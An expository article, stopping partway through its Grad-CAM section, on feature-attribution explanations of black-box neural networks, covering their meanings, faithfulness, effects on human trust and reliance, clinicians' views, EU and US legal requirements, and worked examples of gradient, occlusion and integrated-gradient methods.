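# Feature attribution as an explanation of black-box networks, and its effect on human trust

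## What a feature attribution claims to explain

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a trained machine learning model. For one input and one output, a technique gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. The parts can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the lab values in a patient's record. For an image, the numbers form an attribution map (also called a saliency map), which software usually draws as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers have proposed dozens of these techniques, mostly for deep neural networks, and the intended users include doctors, loan officers and judges.

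A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to produce the input to the next layer. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples until the network's final output is close to the labels. *CheXNet* (2017), an early and well-known medical example, is a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia, along with a heatmap of the areas that point most strongly to the disease. A doctor using such a system might see a probability of 85 percent and a red patch over the lower right lung.

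Engineers call a network like this a black box because a person cannot follow its millions of multiplications to a reason for its output. This is true even when nothing is secret and anyone with the file can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) notes that even finding the parts of an image responsible for an output is often hard or impossible by direct inspection. Attribution methods are used to look for these parts indirectly.

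The heatmap over the lung is a post-hoc explanation because a separate procedure produces it after training, without changing the network. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short decision tree. The heatmap is also a local explanation because it concerns one output for one patient. A global explanation would describe how the network behaves across a whole dataset.

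### Three meanings of "importance"

Suppose the pixel at the centre of the red patch has a score of 0.3. That score could be the rate at which the pneumonia output would rise if the pixel became very slightly brighter while all the others stayed fixed. This slope is the partial derivative of the output f(x) with respect to the feature xᵢ.

The number could instead measure the effect of removing the pixel, which is the output with the pixel minus the output without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a nineteenth-century rule for finding causes by comparing a case that has some factor with a case that lacks it. A trained network needs a value for every pixel, so removal has to be simulated. Covert and colleagues count 26 published methods that do this. Some put in a neutral value such as zero, some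 average the output over many possible values of the feature, and some train separate models without the feature. The choice can matter a good deal. Air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a black square over the red patch may look more like healthy tissue than missing data.

The number could also be a share of credit. Here the calculation starts from a reference input x̃, a "nothing there" case such as an all-black image, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the features:

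r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = f(x) − f(x̃)

If the network returns 0.85 for the patient and 0.05 for the black image, the scores of all the pixels have to add up to 0.80.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A linear model predicts a customer's capital in ten years from two investments, which one might call the bond and the start-up:

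C = 1.05 · bond + 10 · start-up

The customer puts $100,000 into the bond and $1,000 into the start-up, so the model predicts $115,000. A reference customer, added here to the original example to show credit as well, holds the same $100,000 in the bond but only $200 in the start-up.

| | Bond | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Slope: gain per extra dollar | $1.05 | $10 |
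| Removal: loss if the amount drops to zero | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Credit against the reference customer | $0 | $8,000 |

The start-up matters almost ten times as much as the bond when measured by slope, which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. The bond accounts for most of the money when measured by removal. It gets no credit for the $8,000 difference between the two customers, because both hold the same amount of it. All of these figures are correct, and nothing in the model is hidden.

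Removal and credit differ in the table only because the comparison changed from zero to another customer. With the same comparison for both, a linear model gives identical numbers. A deep network is not linear, so the two can differ even with the same comparison. For example, a network might give a pneumonia score of 1 if at least one lung shows a cloudy area and 0 otherwise. If a patient has cloudy areas in both lungs, blanking out either area leaves the score at 1, so the removal effect of each is zero. But compared with a clear film, there is a full point of credit to divide, presumably half to each lung. One number per feature is too little to record how features act together. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for the methods they studied, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only where the model behaves linearly.

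(A warning about words: Ancona and colleagues use "local" for slopes and "global" for contributions, although both concern a single input. The more common usage is the one above, one output against the whole dataset.)

The same split shows up in networks that have learned from data. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases in which they knew exactly how each feature affected the outcome. One feature had an average value of 2 and added its own value to the result. Slope methods gave it a score of about 1 in every case. Its contribution should average 2 when measured from zero, and its scores centre on zero when measured from the average case. Koenen and Wright think popular methods often disagree about which features matter most mainly because they measure different things,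 whereas other researchers had treated the disagreement as a problem with the quality of the explanations. If Koenen and Wright are right, two conflicting heatmaps of one X-ray can both be sound. A doctor would still have trouble using them, because a heatmap isn't labelled with its reference input or with whether a red patch shows slope, removal or credit.

### What an attribution leaves open

All these quantities describe the network's function. They do not by themselves justify conclusions about the disease, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show with a two-feature model in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose the model has to predict Y, X₂ is a nuisance variable unrelated to Y, and the measurement X₁ mixes them so that X₁ = Y − X₂. The best possible model adds the two features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y, so both have a weight of 1. If Y is 5 and X₂ is 3, the model receives 2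 and 3 and correctly returns 5. An attribution measured from zero then credits X₂ with 3 of the 5 points, even though X₂ alone carries no information about Y and changing X₂ in the world would not change Y.

Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A reading of 150 might be 30 points above normal for one patient and 10 points above normal for a much older one. A good model has to correct for this, so it gives age a sizeable weight. A doctor who sees age near the top of the list of important features may well conclude that the disease is one of old age.

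A defender of attributions could reply that the score on age is accurate because the model does use age, in that its predictions get worse without it. Haufe and colleagues agree that they get worse, but question what "using a feature" means when, as in the two-feature example, the model's output is statistically independent of that feature. This disagreement is partly about the word "using", but a practical difficulty remains however the word is defined. A bright spot outside the lung might be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as one hospital's mark on its films. It might also be a harmless correction for a factor such as the image's exposure. Telling these apart requires knowledge of how the data came about, which a map of the network's function does not contain.

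A heatmap also doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The procedure can produce a map for any output, including a false alarm. *CheXNet* reports an F1 score of 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. F1 here measures agreement with radiologists' labels, and a perfect score is 1. The result was strong for 2017, but the network still disagreed with the labels in many cases, and the procedure could produce a heatmap for each of them.

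A feature attribution map also doesn't show what the network recognised in the highlighted region. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an argument for models that need no separate explanation, gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same. Anyone who sees only the map for the correct answer will think too highly of both the map and the network. Likewise, a red patch over the lower right lung on the X-ray is compatible with a network that responds to infection, to fluid, or to the shadow where two ribs cross.

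### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers can misread an accurate heatmap, as described so far, but a heatmap can also be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

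An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. If the pneumonia network relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight that corner and seem absurd to a radiologist. A map that highlighted the lung would look sensible but misrepresent what the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

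Plausibility is hard to keep out of an evaluation. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) remark in *EvalAttAI*, a paper on attribution maps for photographs and medical images, that the first instinct is to look at a map and see whether it makes sense. Some scoring schemes measure plausibility by counting how many of the pixels a map marks as important fall inside an outline that a person drew around the object. An unfaithful map can also score highly, because the score only measures how well the map matches that outline.

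Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude the seemingly more objective test of whether people do better at their task with the explanation. Suppose that a heatmap for a text classifier highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the classifier when it was right and do better overall, even though every heatmap misdescribed what drove the output. This fictional and deliberately extreme case shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence.

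Researchers can check a map against the network, for instance by deleting the highlighted parts and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such checks assume each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They don't endorse this assumption, and it fails for the patient with two cloudy lungs. Nielsen and colleagues report no consensus on the best way to measure faithfulness. Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

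### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

The evidence also depends on two terms that describe the user, trust and reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust, in which a person expects a system to help with their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing whether people act on the system's advice. A common measure of reliance is weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice. A radiologist who starts at 30 percent, sees the network's estimate of 80 percent and settles on 50 has moved 20 of a possible 50 points, a weight of advice of 0.4.

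Studies of trust are hard to interpret when reliance on a system is confused with self-reported trust in it. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, and found that heatmaps and example-based explanations raised trust. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm and found no effect on trust. These results do not contradict each other, because Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's predictions, while Cheng's group used a survey scale.

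Attitude and behaviour can also differ within one experiment. In work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate user trust, reports discrepancies between questionnaires and behaviour in several more studies. These discrepancies can arise because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task influence how people use advice, regardless of how much they trust its source.

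Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people trust a model to do something in particular, such as diagnose pneumonia correctly or treat patients of different races alike. The paper calls this a contract. A model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract, and a person trusts it if they believe that it is and accept the risk that it is not. A questionnaire after a trivial task with nothing at stake therefore does not measure trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

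Under that definition, trust is warranted only if the model's actual quality causes it. People who trust a model because of its polished interface will often be right, since a large budget tends to pay for both a good interface and a good model. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay just as high if somebody made the model worse. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose a test: measure trust, change how good the model really is, and measure trust again. In the X-ray example, one would degrade the network without telling the doctors. If their trust fell, the network's quality was at least part of the reason for it. If it held steady because the maps still highlighted the lungs, it was unwarranted. By the same logic, distrust is not a failure when the model cannot keep its contract, and an explanation that makes doctors suspicious of a bad network helps them.

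Reliance must similarly be compared with how often the network is right. Suppose a radiologist follows the network in 90 of 100 cases and the network is wrong in 20. Even if the radiologist rejects only wrong answers, they still follow 10 wrong ones, which is over-reliance. If a heatmap then raises the number of cases followed from 90 to 95, the radiologist follows at least 15 wrong answers.

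## Why explanations are sought in high-risk work

In a hospital that buys the pneumonia network, people might want its output explained for different reasons. The radiologist wants to know whether to believe the 85 percent. An engineer wants to know whether the network will still work on another hospital's films. A patient with a wrong diagnosis wants to know who is responsible, and the manager who paid for the system wants doctors to use it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), a study of models for public policy, lists similar aims: exposing unfairness, debugging, auditing, increasing trust and adoption, and helping people appeal decisions such as a refused loan. An attribution that serves one of these aims may be useless for another.

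### What each purpose demands

To catch an error, the radiologist needs something that tends to look different when the network is wrong. A heatmap can help if it highlights an absurd place, such as the patient's shoulder, but a wrong answer can also come with a sensible map. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give the example of a breast scan that a network classes as high-risk. Even if the highlighted features seem relevant, they give a physician little reason to accept the output, particularly one who disagrees with it. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between an explanation, which describes how a reasoner arrived at a judgement, and a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A heatmap is at best an explanation, whereas a confidence score helps the radiologist more directly, provided that about 85 percent of the patients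 who get a score of 85 percent really have pneumonia. Heatmaps are probably least helpful when the network misses a disease, because the map may leave the overlooked spot uncoloured.

Finding a shortcut is a job for developers and auditors, who have time to examine thousands of films. Attributions suit this job better. If the maps keep highlighting the corner where one hospital prints its mark, an auditor can cover the mark, run the network again and see whether the output changes. The map only has to suggest a possible shortcut, which the second test can confirm or reject. But the map must be faithful enough to highlight the corner, and the shortcut must have a location. If one hospital's machine produces slightly brighter films than another's, the difference is spread over the whole image, so no highlighted patch will reveal it.

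Accountability requires someone with a duty to answer for the result, and records of which version of the network ran, on what data, what the doctor saw and what the doctor then did. Attributions add little to either. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) gives an example from consumer credit. In 2019 Apple's credit card business offered a woman one-twentieth of her husband's credit limit, and its representatives reportedly told her, "It's just the algorithm." Feature scores might have shown her what counted against her, but not who had approved the system or whether anyone had checked it for discrimination. In a self-driving car, nobody can read a heatmap in the second before a collision, so an explanation is mainly useful to investigators afterwards. They first need the sensor recordings and the exact software, which let them rerun the network and compute as many attributions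 as they like.

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about them it used, in case one is false, and what would have changed the result. An attribution can identify the facts, but whether it can also show what would have changed the result depends on the model. Suppose a lender requires 620 points and an applicant scores 580. An attribution that uses the average customer as its reference input gives her address a score of −25. In a simple points system, an average address would bring her to 605 and the lender would still refuse her. In a neural network, the address may interact with her income and age, so she can't infer from the −25 how many points she would gain by moving. A counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, would help her more.

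Winning adoption is the only purpose for which an explanation need not be faithful. Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers have reason to build systems that clinicians can understand, even if clinicians' preference for them is a prejudice, because patients don't benefit from a system their doctors avoid. They point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is common when the algorithm seems opaque. A sensible-looking heatmap might well overcome some of it, but could also win unwarranted trust for a bad network.

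### What clinicians say they want

*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, radiology, surgery and oncology. Each clinician saw three explanations of a made-up example based on patient records. One was a bar chart of feature scores from SHAP, a popular attribution method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Another was a counterfactual explanation, and the third was a short set of weighted rules that served as the model itself, so a reader could trace the prediction.

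The clinicians tended to prefer the feature scores, which they could read at a glance. But the simplicity made some suspicious. One found such a chart "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether things were really that simple. Counterfactuals took longer to read and offered more depth, although one interviewee objected that they amount to looking at other patients instead of the one in the room. Rules made a prediction more believable and gave a sense of control, but two interviewees thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

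Interviewees also wanted information that none of the three formats provided. They wanted to see how certain the model was, and in about half of the interviews they asked for background on it, such as the training data, the sample size and how the developers had validated it. A third of the interviewees said that trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, much as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. One clinician distinguished trust from responsibility and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought".

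Röber and colleagues recruited this small group by word of mouth, and it probably leans towards people with strong views on AI. The interviewees were already familiar with feature scores and said this might bias them. Still, other interviews have found similar wishes. Röber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which ten clinicians valued feature scores for drawing attention to relevant characteristics of a patient but also wanted a certainty score. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues from the same year, pathologists asked how conservative or liberal a tool's decisions were and what kind of data had gone into it.

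Mingels and Penders (2026) revisited 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, also in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to act on an output within their existing routines. The clinicians' needs varied with their role and clinical setting. They also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

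These interviews record what clinicians prefer, which may not improve their diagnoses. They do suggest that clinicians welcome feature scores as one item among several, and would miss a certainty score or a validation report if a hospital replaced either with a heatmap.

### What the law requires

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it does not require feature attributions or any other particular technique. United States guidance on decision-support software does not require feature attributions either.

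The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the older of the two main European laws. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

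The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. That is a crude feature attribution, and an Austrian court found that it did not let her understand how the score had come about. According to a second Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

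The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which comes close to a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an account that is plausible but unfaithful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

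Patients can make less use of this ruling than borrowers. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most medical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. The human oversight that should protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Article 22 could still come to cover more medical AI. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. One could argue the same about a network's output when a doctor almost always follows it, but the 2023 case concerned credit.

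The newer law is the AI Act of 2024, which puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems transparent enough for a hospital or other user to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, stay alert to over-reliance, and override the output. A developer could offer attribution maps as part of meeting both articles, but could also try other methods.

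Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but not software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Ankolekar describes the Act as giving patients a legal basis for demanding transparency about AI in their care, but a patient whose X-ray was misread by a network would probably have no claim under Article 86.

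Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. But it depends on a high-risk category whose rules do not apply yet, so its force in the meantime is unclear.

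In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Food and Drug Administration guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the software's logic in plain language, along with its data and validation, but does not specify an explanation technique. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, so a chest X-ray network is a medical device even if it provides a heatmap.

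### Whether an explanation is needed at all

Some philosophers and doctors think the demand for explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues set out the case that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care most that a treatment works. If a simpler model makes more mistakes, those mistakes harm patients' health, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for the risk.

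Both sides can draw on a well-known example from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015). A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. Defenders of tested accuracy reply that the network's forecast was right for patients who receive the usual care. They say the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, which a hospital can prevent by testing a system for each decision and allowing only the uses that pass. This reply works if somebody thinks to run the right test, and a visible weight on asthma can reveal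 that a test is missing.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that, given the comparison with drugs, a rule against all opaque systems can't be justified. The comparison doesn't settle whether doctors do better with systems they understand. The group also observes that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee a healthier patient, since the result depends on how doctors use the output, and that even the most accurate systems lack evidence that they benefit patients. The comparison with aspirin therefore sets a demanding standard for networks, since drug trials can measure what happens to patients, whereas a network's accuracy on stored images measures only how often it agrees with the labels.

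Hatherley and colleagues propose that a less accurate but more interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients, partly because accuracy matters less for some jobs. Some of the pathologists in Cai's study saw the AI's role as pointing out suspicious regions that they would examine anyway, and one said that for this "it doesn't have to be very accurate". That is plausible for a second look at a slide, but much less so for a system that decides which slides a pathologist sees. Interpretability doesn't guarantee healthier patients any more than accuracy does, so the proposal needs the same kind of evidence that Hatherley and colleagues find missing from the case for accuracy. They object only to always putting accuracy first, and don't reject black boxes in medicine.

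The main participants in this dispute have given little support to the compromise of keeping an accurate black box and attaching a post-hoc explanation such as a heatmap. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current post-hoc explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants models that are interpretable by design. Hatherley and colleagues add that a post-hoc explanation introduces its own uncertainty, and that one meant for an engineer may mean nothing to a doctor. London considers a heatmap unnecessary if testing has already shown that the system is reliable.

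### Whether accuracy and interpretability trade off

Much of this dispute would disappear if an interpretable model could always match the best black box. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which launched a large research programme on explainable AI in 2016, described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off.

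A small piece of mathematics supports each side. Let M be the set of all models that a developer could build and S the smaller set of those that a person can follow. Every member of S is also in M, so the lowest error in M cannot be higher than the lowest error in S:

min error over M ≤ min error over S

Requiring interpretability therefore cannot improve the best possible model. But the best interpretable model may perform just as well, and developers don't get the best possible model anyway. They get whatever training finds with limited data, and a larger set of models offers more ways to fit accidental patterns that will not recur in new patients. Whether interpretable models perform better or worse in practice, and by how much, depends on the task.

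Rudin expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy where the features have a natural meaning, as lab values do. Hatherley and colleagues report that she also thinks interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find problems in their data and do better on the next attempt. For images, where deep networks dominate, she and Joanna Radin cite several studies that built interpretability into a network without a significant loss of accuracy.

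Bell and colleagues compared the accuracy of black-box and interpretable models on two public datasets. The models predicted which students in 1,044 Portuguese school records would fail, and which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The black boxes were large collections of decision trees, and the interpretable models were single decision trees and several kinds of linear model. On both datasets, the best black box got 89 percent of cases right and the best interpretable model 88 percent. The gap was larger when Bell and colleagues assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so that only the top of each model's ranking mattered. Precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, was then 85 percent for the best black box and 78 percent for the best interpretable model. When a tutoring scheme had places for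 only a quarter of the students, the best model of each kind reached 77 percent. Whether there was a trade-off depended on the measure and the dataset. Neither dataset contained images, and Bell and colleagues trained no deep networks.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand the supposedly interpretable models. In each of two surveys, 168 people who worked in education or real estate tried one black box and one interpretable model. They had to predict a model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was the most important.

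The result counts against the assumption that users can understand a model simply because it belongs to a family that engineers call interpretable. It does not show that black boxes are as easy to understand as simple models, because all participants, including those with a black box, received an overall ranking of the features. The question about the most important feature also confused some participants, and predicting one output is very different from noticing that an output is wrong.

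In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that many apparent conflicts between accuracy and interpretability disappear once developers specify where they will use a model and for what. They count a conflict as a genuine trade-off only if developers cannot meet both aims and each option is better in some respects, which makes the choice hard. Once the purpose is precise, developers may find a model that meets both aims, or one option may be clearly better. For a risk score based on a dozen lab values, Bell's results and Rudin's argument make it reasonable to try a simple model first and keep it if a black box performs no better. Chest X-rays are a harder case because the gap may be real, and someone would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. But developers can only know the size of the gap if they have seriously tried to build an interpretable model,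 and Rudin complains that belief in the trade-off leads many of them not to try.

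## How the main methods compute an attribution

A small formula is enough to show how the main methods treat the patient with two cloudy lungs. Let a and b be the strength of two signs of disease, one in each lung, from 0 (absent) to 1 (unmistakable). The detector computes

f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

A film with neither sign gives 1 − 1 = 0. A film with one full sign or both gives 1, so either sign is enough. The operation max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Many deep networks use it as their nonlinear step, so this detector is a very small neural network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same kind of network to illustrate saturation, where further evidence no longer changes the output.

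In the example, the patient has both signs, (1, 1), and the reference input is a clear film, (0, 0). Only some methods satisfy completeness, the rule that the shares of credit add up to the difference between the two outputs, here 1 − 0 = 1.

### The input gradient

The simplest attribution is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Software finds it by backpropagation, which is also part of training. After the network has processed the image, a second pass runs from the output back to the input and multiplies the slopes of all the steps on the way. In training, the result shows how to adjust the weights. For an attribution, the weights stay fixed and the slopes with respect to the pixels are the result. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew them as a map with the score

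Mᵢⱼ = |∂f/∂xᵢⱼ|

for the pixel in row i and column j. For a colour image they took the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. One forward and one backward pass give a score for every pixel.

The justification for using slopes as scores is that a complicated function is nearly linear close to any one image, and the slopes are the weights of that linear approximation. A large score means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the change, so a pixel that counts against pneumonia looks the same as one that counts for it. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute-value version out of their comparison for that reason.

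The output levels off once a + b reaches 1. For the patient at (1, 1), a + b is 2, so both slopes are zero and the attribution is (0, 0).

Two common variants start from the same slopes. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature, which gives 0 × 1 = 0 for both signs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their slopes, usually to smooth a speckled map. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each sign, a + b falls below 1 in about 8 percent of the copies, so each sign gets a score of about 0.08.

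### Occlusion

Occlusion measures the effect of removal. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a patch is

f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The result is easy to understand because it comes from an experiment on the network that anyone can repeat.

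The method needs a new forward pass for every position of the square. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,176 extra passes to cover one pixel at a time, but only 196 to cover it in separate squares of 16 by 16. The size of the square also changes the result. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of the same photograph with squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. A small square may hide too little of the object to stop the network from recognizing it.

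In the two-sign example, removing either sign leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives (0, 0).

Occlusion agrees with the gradient because both measure the flat part of the function. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero reference, a feature's occlusion score equals its value times the output's average slope as that feature rises from zero while the others keep their actual values. Here b stays at 1 while a rises, so the output doesn't change and a's score is zero.

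### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but moves all the features together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start at the reference input x̃ and go in a straight line to the actual input x. For an image with a black reference, this amounts to slowly turning up the brightness. The score of feature i is its total change times its average slope on the way:

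IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + α(x − x̃)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input.

In the example, both signs equal α at each point of the line, so the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The slope with respect to each sign is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Each slope therefore averages 0.5 along the line, and each sign changes by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

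The integrated gradients of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x̃), the difference between the network's outputs at the input x and the baseline x̃. This holds for any network whose slopes exist almost everywhere on the straight line from x̃ to x, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its change. Adding up these changes gives f(x) − f(x̃), and adding up only one feature's terms gives its integrated gradient.

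Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness lets the user check whether there are enough points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so each sign gets 0.4. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that more points are needed.

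A curved path from the reference to the input would also give a complete attribution, but it could divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats two interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to some of their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Anyone who accepts one of those sets therefore has a mathematical reason to use the straight line.

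### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from a layer inside the network instead of the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors, called filters, over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to more complex shapes.

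Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and compute the slope of the class score y with respect to every cell. Averaging the slopes over the Z cells of a map gives the map a single weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

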